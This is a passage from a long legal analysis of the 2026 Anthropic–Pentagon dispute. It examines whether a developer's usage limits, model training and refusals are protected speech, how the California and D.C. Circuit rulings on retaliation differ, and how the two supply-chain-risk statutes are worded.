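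Because a developer can win so little in court, these technical arrangements may matter more than the contract's wording. A filter can block a request immediately, without the developer having to prove damages. It also gives OpenAI more practical power to refuse the military than Anthropic had under its two contract terms, which Hegseth called a veto.

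## Whether the limits are themselves protected expression

A filter lets a developer block a request, but it does not give the developer a legal right to keep the filter if the government wants it removed. The First Amendment could give the developer that right if the filter, or the rule behind it, were the developer's own speech. An official who demanded its removal would then be acting much like one who told a newspaper what to print.

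People who make this argument often fail to distinguish four things. Suppose Anthropic objects to using AI to identify people at demonstrations. Its chief executive can publish an essay against the practice, its lawyers can write a ban into the Pentagon's contract, and its researchers can train the model to decline such requests. When an analyst uploads phone location data and asks for names, the model can refuse and explain why. Everyone agrees that the essay is speech. Lawyers disagree about whether the contract term, the training and the model's answer are, and a court could protect one of them without protecting the others.

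### Arguing for a limit

The government told the California court that even Anthropic's arguments fell outside the First Amendment. It said "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", because the company's statements were part of a contract negotiation. Judge Lin disagreed, relying on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's positions in bargaining as speech, often on matters of great public concern. She read the First Amendment as covering both what Anthropic told the Pentagon in private about its two limits and what Amodei published. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the amendment "squarely protects" the company's advocacy, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

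*Janus* gives less support for treating the limits themselves as protected expression. A teachers' union that argues for smaller classes is speaking, but the class sizes in the final agreement are not speech, and a school board that rejects the demand has not censored anyone. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert 2026) described Anthropic as claiming that the government punished it for publicly expressing its view and "sticking to" it. The First Amendment protects expressing the view, but sticking to it meant refusing to sign, which is harder to classify as protected expression.

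### Writing the limit into a contract

A contract is made of words, but its terms mostly create duties. A term banning surveillance binds the customer whether or not anyone reads it as an opinion. Legislatures also routinely regulate contract terms. If every term were protected expression, a law that stops landlords from disclaiming their duty to make repairs would need the same kind of justification as censorship.

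In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf imagined a company that sells humane traps to the National Park Service on condition that they are used only to relocate wolves. The service then asks for a right to any lawful use, and the company suspects that it wants to kill the wolves to please ranchers. If the company refuses and the government penalises it, Dorf argued, the government has retaliated against it for refusing to take part in something it thinks wrong. The company may refuse on principle and make speeches about it, "but the refusal itself is not speech". He noted that Hobby Lobby, a retail chain that objected to covering some contraceptives in its health insurance, relied chiefly on a statute protecting religious exercise. That statute would not help Anthropic, because its objections are secular.

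The closest Supreme Court precedent, *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), also involved the armed forces. Law schools had restricted military recruiters because the forces excluded openly gay people. Congress threatened to withdraw federal money from universities that did not give the military the same access as other employers, and the schools argued that this made them carry the military's message. All eight justices who took part rejected the argument, because the law governed what schools had to do, "not what they may or may not say". The Court also reasoned that the exclusion needed an explanation to convey a message, and only the explanation was clearly speech. Without one, someone who saw recruiters interviewing students off campus could not tell whether the school disapproved of the military or had run out of rooms.

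That test is a problem for Anthropic because an outsider who sees that the Pentagon does not use Claude in autonomous weapons cannot tell whether Anthropic objected or another model was cheaper. Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief argued in the alternative that, even if its negotiating stance was conduct, the company meant the refusal to convey its principles on AI safety. The brief said Hegseth understood it that way, since he complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Courts ask roughly whether a symbolic act, such as burning a flag, was meant to convey a message and whether the audience would understand it. But Amodei had published his reasons the day before Hegseth's post, so Hegseth's anger is at least as much evidence of how he understood the statement as of how he understood the refusal.

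One difference from *FAIR* helps Anthropic. The law schools challenged an act of Congress, and the Court deferred to Congress's constitutional power to raise armies, whereas Hegseth's demand rested on his own memorandum. This difference affects how much justification the government needs, but it doesn't make a contract term speech.

### Training a model to refuse

The case for protection is stronger here, because training a model can involve much writing and judgement about values. FIRE and its co-signers argued that the government cannot force a model to operate without safeguards, just as it cannot force a newspaper to print articles on topics it chooses.

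The oldest cases behind this argument concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish encryption source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Federal appeals courts sided with them in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) and *Junger v. Daley* (2000), because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another.

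Neither case fully supports the slogan "code is speech". The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The judges had also written, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." In *Junger* the court accepted that the government may regulate what code does, under a more lenient test than courts apply to censorship. A year later another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the unlocking. A trained model is harder to protect than source code because its weights are billions of numbers that programmers can't read as an explanation of anything. Claude's written constitution is readable, but Anthropic could keep publishing it whatever it agreed with the Pentagon.

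*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) offers a different comparison, with editors. Florida and Texas had limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority said that a company choosing which posts to include in a feed is creating its own expressive product. A trained refusal looks something like an editor's rejection. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticised the ruling. That distinction might favour refusals.

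The comparison with editors is imperfect. A social media company offers its feed to the public as a compilation, and readers can see roughly what it favours, whereas a Pentagon analyst who meets a refusal just has a tool that won't do the job. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to work out which those are. Anthropic has a better answer than most developers would, because its staff wrote out its model's principles at length.

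Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, drew on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden, then a law student at Cornell, argued that Anthropic expresses itself in writing its model's constitution and in training, during which researchers decide, for example, whether a model refuses too often or has become preachy. On this view, the weights are the finished work, and the First Amendment protects the values a company puts into them just as it protects the message a designer puts into a website's code. One advantage of this argument is that it does not depend on the model's answers being anyone's speech.

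I would not expect *303 Creative* to fully persuade a court that the limits are protected expression. Both sides in that case had agreed beforehand that the websites were expressive, so the justices never had to decide how to tell whether a product is expressive. Each site would also have celebrated a particular marriage, whereas Claude Gov summarises reports, translates documents and sorts data. It is hard to identify the message Anthropic would send by supplying a version that also matches phones to names. The Pentagon was also a customer, and a couple who hire someone else after the designer refuses them have not violated her rights. There would have to be some further compulsion, such as a penalty for refusing or an order to retrain the model.

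Özden also mistakenly assumed that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution. Hegseth had demanded a change to the contract, which would not have altered the model. Claude Gov might still have refused some surveillance requests afterwards. If the Pentagon had then demanded that Anthropic train the model to stop refusing, Özden's argument would have fitted the facts much better.

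The reason for a refusal may also matter. At a panel in Congress held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of the things developers do to build a chatbot are expressive "but a lot of them are not", and that it is hard to tell which. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, the trade association that brought *Moody*, said the expressive choices include whether a model has a sense of humour and how firmly it contradicts a mistaken user. Under Iorio's distinction, one of Anthropic's two limits could be expressive and the other not. Claude's refusal to assist mass surveillance would express something like an opinion if Anthropic trained it to refuse because the company considers the practice undemocratic. A refusal to do autonomous targeting would be closer to a safety limit, like the maximum load on a crane, if the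 reason for it was that the model makes too many mistakes.

Özden acknowledged a drawback to protecting training: a law regulating a model's values would have to survive strict scrutiny, meaning that the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. In Özden's hypothetical example, a 2036 statute that forbids training civilian robots to kill might fail that test. Without protection, however, Congress could pass a "Patriotic AI Act" requiring every model to support the president. Özden thought this was the worse danger, and noted that legislators could avoid the problem with the robot statute by banning the killing instead of the training. The Senate committee's prohibitions already take roughly that form. They restrict what the Pentagon does with AI, so a developer's right to choose its model's values would not block them.

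### The model's answers

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, issued the first important ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, and she sued its developer, Character Technologies. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

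In the ruling covered by Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, Judge Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words, and she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive them. The article's title makes the ruling sound more final than it was.

Garcia had argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human being's intent to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center, the two sides disputed the relevance of a case about a talking cat named Blackie, in which the judges saw no need for his owners to assert his rights because he "can clearly speak for himself". Critics of Judge Conway's ruling worried more about censorship. Barthold (2026) argued in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, and that treating it that way is better than letting the government decide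 what a model may answer. The free speech group FIRE (2025) filed a brief supporting an early appeal.

No appeals court ruled on the free speech defence in Garcia's case, because the parties settled in January 2026. Other courts now face the same defence. In October a widow whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University asked a federal court to reject it in her suit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

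A victory for the chatbot companies would be of limited help to Anthropic, because they are defending their models' output, while Anthropic would be defending its model's refusals. The part of their argument that Judge Conway accepted, the users' right to receive information, would work against Anthropic, since the user here is the Pentagon and it wants more answers. A developer that claims its model's answers as its own speech may also find it harder to avoid responsibility for defamatory ones.

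When Claude operates an autonomous weapon, its output might not be words addressed to anyone. The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for attack were met and launch a strike. A command to a missile is hard to call speech, so the argument is weaker for weapons than for a list of demonstrators' names, which is closer to ordinary speech because it gives a reader information. But the Pentagon would have ordered that list for its own use, and few people would take it as a statement of Anthropic's opinions.

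### Conditions attached to government money

Even if a court held that the limits are speech, the Pentagon could argue that it was paying for the model and could specify what it wanted. Courts assess such arguments under the *unconstitutional conditions* doctrine, which bars the government from using money to obtain what it could not constitutionally command.

The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money for fighting AIDS abroad, but only to organisations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that adopting such a policy would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. The majority held that the government may decide which activities its money pays for, but may not use the money to control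 speech "outside the contours of the program itself". The requirement made organisations profess a belief as their own, unlike a separate rule, not at issue in the case, that barred them from spending the grants on promoting prostitution.

In the same way, the Pentagon can require a speechwriter it hires to write a speech in favour of a new tank, but it cannot make her give up her weekend newspaper column against tanks as a condition of the job.

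An "any lawful use" clause seems to be a condition on the product, since it governs what the customer may do with the model it is paying for. Anthropic could have signed and still published essays against autonomous weapons, kept both bans for its other customers, and trained the commercial Claude as it liked. The law schools in *FAIR* were in a similar position, because they could host the recruiters and still protest against them. The Pentagon can therefore probably insist on the clause when it buys.

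Other demands come closer to controlling the company. Under GSA's first draft clause, a system "must not refuse" on the basis of discretionary policies. This concerns the content of answers, but only from systems that agencies use under their contracts. Hegseth's January instruction to use models free from restrictive usage policies is acceptable if it refers to the version the Pentagon buys, but it would reach beyond the purchase if it ruled out Claude Gov because the commercial Claude has a stricter policy. Hegseth also said he would move to a "more patriotic" service. A rule that suppliers must hold patriotic views would closely resemble the one the Court struck down in 2013.

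In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation relied on the 2013 case only against conditions that reach outside the relevant contracts. FIRE went further in a footnote, arguing that even ending Anthropic's own contract raised serious concerns, because the government may not deny someone a benefit on grounds that infringe free speech, even if they have no right to it. FIRE's argument is right if the Pentagon ended the contract because of what Anthropic said, but the doctrine is of little help to Anthropic if the Pentagon ended it because the product came with unwanted terms.

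### What the 2026 rulings left undecided

In the California case, Judge Lin held that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the Pentagon, "privately and publicly", about its red lines and the reasons for them, but she did not hold that the red lines themselves were speech. Anthropic had also claimed that the government discriminated against it because of the content and viewpoint of its speech. In footnote 10, she wrote that her order did not reach those theories, or a related one based on the right to petition the government. She did not need to, since Anthropic had already won its First Amendment retaliation claim.

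The viewpoint theory could still matter in a later case. To win on retaliation, a company must show that its speech helped cause the penalty, and under the test Judge Lin applied, the government can defeat the claim by proving that it would have acted anyway. On a viewpoint theory, Anthropic would argue that the exclusion itself was based on its opinions, and would cite Hegseth's attack on "Silicon Valley ideology". Courts almost never uphold a measure that penalises private speech for its viewpoint. But Anthropic could win on that theory without showing that a usage restriction is speech, because the penalised viewpoint might be the one in Amodei's essays.

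The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. That finding defeats the speech claim only if the refusal was not itself protected expression. Anthropic argued that the refusal was protected, at least as expressive conduct. In the passage that Reason published, Judge Katsas called the dispute contractual and did not discuss that argument. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

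Neither court's speech ruling depended on whether training a model is expression or whether Claude's answers belong to Anthropic. The rehearing request could bring Anthropic's refusal back before the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company told the court the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The full court could rule for Anthropic on the statute alone, as Judge Henderson would have done, without deciding whether such a refusal is speech.

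## Whether excluding a developer that refuses is unlawful retaliation

Anthropic can win a retaliation claim even if its usage limits are not speech. A company that refuses a contract term usually also explains why, and the First Amendment forbids officials to punish it for the explanation. It is hard to tell whether officials punished the explanation or the refusal. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had then harmed it, but they disagreed about why the government did so.

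### The test for retaliation

A company that sues for retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter a speaker of ordinary firmness, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. If the company shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

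That defence comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher, citing obscene gestures he had made at students and his call to a radio station about a dress code for teachers. Only the call was protected speech. The Supreme Court held that the board could defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision for the gestures alone, because speaking out should not leave a person better off than keeping quiet would have. In Anthropic's case, the refusal corresponds to the gestures and Amodei's public statements to the call.

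The California court applied a version of the test that moves the burden of proof to the government at the last step. AEI, a Washington think tank, summarised Supreme Court precedent as requiring the company to show that the government would not have acted "absent the retaliatory motive". The D.C. Circuit majority also told Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, in the passage that Reason reproduced. Who has the burden matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a judge finds that speech was a substantial motive, but thinks it equally likely that the Pentagon would or would not have excluded a company that refused silently. The company then wins only if the burden is on the government.

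### The California court's evidence of motive

Judge Lin relied on both *Janus* and *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) to show that the First Amendment can protect what a company says in a contract dispute. In *Vullo*, the NRA accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court refused to treat the case as only about business practices, because officials can attack speech by attacking the speaker's commercial relationships.

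The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. Anthropic estimated that it would lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about their association with it. One partner had switched to a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. It did not matter that Anthropic itself kept speaking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records the court's remark in April about the lack of any chill, but that remark concerned harm during the lawsuit, not the test for retaliation.

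Judge Lin began her analysis of motive with the posts of 27 February. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". They announced the punishment publicly before anyone had prepared the formal findings, which she thought made little sense except to make an example of a critic. In March, Dorf on Law had described such insults as "essentially admissions" that the administration was annoyed in part by what Anthropic expressed.

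Both men also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Her reading is open to question, since Trump said in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted to force the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, which is a complaint about a contract.

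Michael's memorandum of 2 March is better evidence than posts written for followers, because he wrote it to justify the designation. He complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He described the risk as growing in stages, as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for a role in approving operations, then used the negotiations for publicity, and finally questioned a military use of Claude.

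Judge Lin concluded that the publicity was the main reason. That seems too strong, since the publicity accounts for only one of the four stages. But Anthropic only had to show that speech was a substantial motive, not the main one. An official came close to conceding this by writing that the company's statements to the press made it more dangerous.

### Whether the Pentagon would have acted anyway

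The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused without saying anything in public. They had to show that the Pentagon would have reached the same decision, not just that it could have done so lawfully.

Judge Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until 24 February, when Hegseth threatened the designation. By then newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks, and Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of AI and discussed them with the New York Times. She also pointed to the government's admission that it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, which suggested that signing would not have protected the company.

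Michael sent his "very close" email on 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile company and a threat to national security. The government argued that an agency trying to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion. She saw parallel efforts to reach a deal in private and punish Anthropic in public, and thought the Pentagon might well have signed quietly after making an example of the company. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told the government's lawyers at the July hearing that the record had "gotten worse for the government" over time.

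Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The two years show that the Pentagon could work under the restrictions, but Hegseth changed the department's policy on 9 January, and a customer may stop accepting a term it used to accept. The two years are better evidence against the claim that the restrictions had always made Anthropic dangerous.

The email seriously weakens the claim that the Pentagon thought Anthropic might sabotage its own model, but it is less clear that it proves retaliation for speech. Hegseth may have used the designation to pressure Anthropic into accepting the clause. If so, we would expect Michael to keep asking for the clause the next day. Even if Hegseth hid his real reason, that reason was not necessarily a dislike of criticism. Using a security law to apply pressure may well be unlawful for other reasons.

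Judge Lin relied on the timing of Hegseth's threat, but the terms of the threat help the government. Hegseth made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" by his deadline, not on whether Amodei went to the press. Three days later the government did roughly what he had threatened. Unless Hegseth was bluffing, the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

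But Hegseth made the threat after the dispute had become public, so anger about the coverage could also have influenced it. The measures were also permanent, whereas someone who only wants leverage usually leaves the other side a way to give in. Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth called his decision final.

### How the D.C. Circuit explained the same events

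Judge Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the two years. In the passage published by Reason, he observed that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract and trying to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued even after Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in democracies in a January essay, and the Pentagon acted only when they failed. Katsas therefore found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion.

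He gave little weight to Hegseth's language, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. He also thought the post was about the contract, since Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct a lesson in "how not *to do business*" with the Pentagon (the judge's emphasis) and had repeated his demand for access for every lawful purpose.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general opinions on AI, but a weaker answer to the claim that it punished Anthropic for Amodei's statement of 26 February. In that statement, Amodei told the public that the Pentagon had made a demand his company could not accept "in good conscience". This could embarrass the Pentagon in a way that an essay about democracies and weapons would not, so an official might put up with years of essays and still want revenge for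 the statement. The D.C. Circuit majority described the protected speech broadly, at one point as support for "greater governmental regulation of AI technology", which makes it easier to show that the Pentagon tolerated that speech.

The published passage also addresses Hegseth's post but not Michael's complaint about the press. A judge can reasonably discount insults on social media, but a complaint about press statements is harder to discount when it appears in the document that gives the official reasons.

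### The government as customer and as ruler

Judges sometimes give the government more freedom to penalize people for their speech when it is managing its own staff or suppliers. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had fired a teacher for writing to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in commenting on public affairs against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for the teacher because his letter had not interfered with his work. A teacher who published confidential pupil records would have a weaker case under the same test.

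The Court extended this balancing to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and constantly criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him too, but that judges should allow for the county's legitimate interests as his customer.

The *Pickering* balancing applies when the state uses what the California court called its "contractual power", for instance to end a contract or turn down a bid. Judge Lin held that the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of sovereign power. A government acting as a dissatisfied customer would stop buying from a supplier, but it would not forbid its other suppliers to deal with that company or permanently shut it out of every other part of the government. She also thought that the public denunciations were meant to influence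 other AI companies and contractors, and that a state regulating the behaviour of third parties is acting as a sovereign rather than a customer. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the balancing does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts.

Judge Lin applied the balancing test anyway, in case an appeals court disagreed, and Anthropic still won. Under this test, the government had to show that its interests outweighed the company's interest in speaking. The government said it was guarding against the risk that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its model. She found that a ban covering agencies with no role in national security went far beyond that concern.

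The government's own conduct also made the fear hard to believe. Hegseth had talked about using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant Anthropic was essential to national defence. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

She distinguished *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a Ninth Circuit decision from earlier in 2026 that the government had cited. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points issued alongside an executive order, and the judges found that the president would have issued the order anyway. Here, the measures themselves contained the hostile language.

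The weak point in this part of the ruling is that it treats all the measures together. The government had agreed to that approach, which was probably a mistake because the broadest measures were the hardest to defend. Removing Claude only from the Pentagon's own systems would look much more like a customer's decision. Thayer complained that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That complaint has some force for a Pentagon-only exclusion, but very little for the other measures.

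### The order to every agency

Trump's order covered agencies that had no part in the dispute. According to the California court, the personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the head of the federal housing finance regulator said the agency was dropping all Anthropic products. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. As far as the ruling shows, none of these agencies had asked Anthropic for an "any lawful use" clause, so a disagreement about that clause does not explain their decisions.

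Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim against the order because it had not shown that the president clearly lacked any constitutional authority to issue it. But agencies must still act lawfully when they carry out a president's instructions. Anthropic also sued under 5 U.S.C. § 558, part of the general law governing agency action. Section 558(b) forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order unless it acts within its powers and "as authorized by law".

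Judge Lin rejected the agencies' defence that they had merely been doing "internal IT housekeeping", because many of them had said they were carrying out the president's order and their decisions ended Anthropic's chances of doing business with them. In another setting the defence would be a good one, since an agency does not sanction a supplier just by changing its software. She ruled against nine agencies under Section 558, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps and won on this claim, though they lost on free speech.

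The Section 558 claim depends heavily on the constitutional ones. In Judge Lin's view, the agencies' orders were not "authorized by law" because they violated the First Amendment and Anthropic's right to a fair hearing. If an appeals court reversed her on both points, the Section 558 claim would probably fail too.

### The ban on contractors' dealings

Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic went further than the president's order. Read literally, it barred a company that makes tyres for army trucks from using Claude to answer letters from motorists. Judge Lin called this a *secondary boycott*, meaning pressure on a target through those who deal with it.

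The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order a ban, and that his post was not a final decision a court could review. Yet the department never withdrew the ban, and at the hearing in March its lawyers refused to agree to an order blocking it.

Judge Lin held that the ban was final. The secretary himself had issued it, with immediate effect, and law firms were already advising contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon also had no need to sue anyone who ignored the ban. It has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could decline to renew the tyre company's contract without giving a reason. A contractor with much more to lose from the Pentagon than from Anthropic would not wait to find out whether the post was legally valid.

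The ban is the easiest part of the case. Anthropic did not need the First Amendment to defeat it, because an official cannot prohibit private business without legal authority. The ban is also useful evidence of motive, because it did nothing to help the armed forces get a dependable model.

### What the California court ordered

Judge Lin declared the measures unlawful. She set aside Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation, so they no longer have legal effect, and issued a permanent injunction against the agencies. The detailed terms of this relief are in a separate order.

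The government asked Judge Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit had done that in August in the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company without proper notice. Judge Lin refused because the mistakes in Anthropic's case went beyond procedure, and because the government had not shown any harm from the five months her preliminary injunction had already blocked the measures. She denied a seven-day delay for a similar reason.

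Because setting the measures aside would not affect an order by the president, who was not a party, the injunction applies to the agencies that would carry the order out. The Supreme Court did much the same in 1952, when it stopped President Truman's commerce secretary from running steel mills that Truman had ordered him to seize.

The order leaves every agency free to stop dealing with Anthropic for lawful reasons, such as a competitor's lower price, but not because the president told it to punish the company. This will be hard to police, because an official who wants to please the White House can choose a competitor and cite its lower price as the reason. Still, the order appears to have left room for ordinary business to resume. The General Services Administration, which suspended Claude on 27 February, was offering agencies discounts on it by October.

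### Whether the rulings conflict

Judge Lin reviewed a different designation from the one before the D.C. Circuit, and also ruled on the president's order to other agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings, neither of which was before that court. One can accept everything Judge Katsas wrote about why the Pentagon removed Claude from its supply chain and still think the government punished speech when it told the housing regulator to stop using Claude.

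The majority played down its conflict with the California court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with that court's conclusions under Section 3252. But the remark concerned the meaning of that narrower statute, not the reason for the exclusion.

The rulings are very hard to reconcile on why Hegseth acted. Judge Lin attributed the punishment to the publicity, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed it to the refusal, though both courts had the same post and nearly the same timeline before them. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations, and the Pentagon drew on a memorandum by Michael to justify each. It is not plausible that he used one statute because of Amodei's criticism and the other only because of a contract term.

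Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's rehearing petition cites the conflict with the California ruling, conflicts with higher authority, and the importance of the case. The last two arguments probably matter more, because disagreement with a trial court elsewhere is not a usual ground for rehearing by the full court.

The September ruling may also help the government if it appeals the California judgment. Summary judgment is proper only if no reasonable factfinder could find for the other side on the facts that matter. Motives often have to be inferred, and two appeals judges have now drawn the opposite inference from much of the same evidence. Anthropic can answer that the California record contained more, including the measures that went beyond the Pentagon, but that argument is much stronger for those measures than for the designation.

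### Three developers

The difference between the courts is easier to see with other companies. Suppose the Pentagon uses several developers' models to translate intercepted messages and asks each developer to drop a ban on using its model to choose targets.

A developer might refuse a contract term without saying anything in public. If it explained its reasons to the Pentagon in private, Judge Lin would count the explanation as protected speech. If its lawyers only crossed out the clause and sent the draft back, it would have to argue that the refusal itself was expression, which neither court decided. Either way, it would struggle to prove a retaliatory motive, because it would have made no public statements for officials to resent. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the developer would almost certainly lose, because refusing an essential term is enough to explain the exclusion. It would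 need to rely on the limits in the exclusion statutes instead.

Under *Mt. Healthy*, a developer that refuses and publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did, should be no better off than one that refuses silently. If the Pentagon would have excluded both, the developer that published loses in either court. Judge Lin's reasoning protects it if the publicity led to a punishment that the silent developer would have escaped, or to a harsher one than the silent developer would have received.

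Suppose two developers refused the Pentagon's terms, one quietly and one publicly. If the Pentagon let the quiet developer's contract run out but declared the other a security risk, even a judge who followed the D.C. Circuit majority should suspect that speech was the cause. That difference in treatment would be the best evidence of retaliation. Anthropic had no such comparison to offer, since Hegseth said that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

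A third developer might sign the clause but keep criticising the Pentagon's use of AI in weapons. It would have the strongest speech claim of the three, because the Pentagon could not rely on the explanation that satisfied the D.C. Circuit. If the Pentagon excluded it a week after it published a critical essay, both courts' reasoning would support a retaliation claim, though the company would still have to show that it was excluded because of its criticism.

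The government could answer that it no longer trusted the company and still feared tampering despite the signature. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, that answer fails if the distrust rests only on the company's criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority did not have to decide that question because Anthropic had refused to sign.

If the Pentagon merely ended this developer's contract, the case would be close to Umbehr's, and a court would ask whether the criticism had damaged the work. An executive who revealed what the Pentagon was translating would probably lose, but one who wrote newspaper columns while the translations arrived on time should win. At the July hearing, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

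## Whether openly stated limits can count as a security risk

A developer that cannot prove retaliation can still argue that the exclusion law does not cover what it did. Anthropic made this argument against both designations, pointing out that it had stated its two limits openly. Congress wrote the exclusion laws with sabotage in mind, and sabotage is usually covert. The California court accepted Anthropic's argument under Section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected it under Section 4713. The two laws use almost the same definition, but the small differences in wording matter a great deal.

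### The wording of the two laws

Each law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will interfere with a product during its life and so affect how it works.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
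| What they might do it to | A national security system, from its design to its maintenance | Information technology products, from their design to their "disposition, or retirement" |
| What harm must follow | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
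| Who can exclude a supplier | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |

An adversary is normally someone hostile, while "any person" could be a loyal supplier. In Section 4713, Congress used "manipulate" in place of both "subvert", which means to undermine, and "degrade", which means to make worse. "Manipulate" can mean skilful handling, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument, or dishonest tampering, as when a trader manipulates a share price. The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about which sense Congress meant.

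The exclusions also differ in reach. Under Section 3252, the Pentagon can keep a supplier out of purchases for national security systems, including parts that a contractor buys for them. In the California case, the Justice Department said the designation under that section applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On that reading, a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

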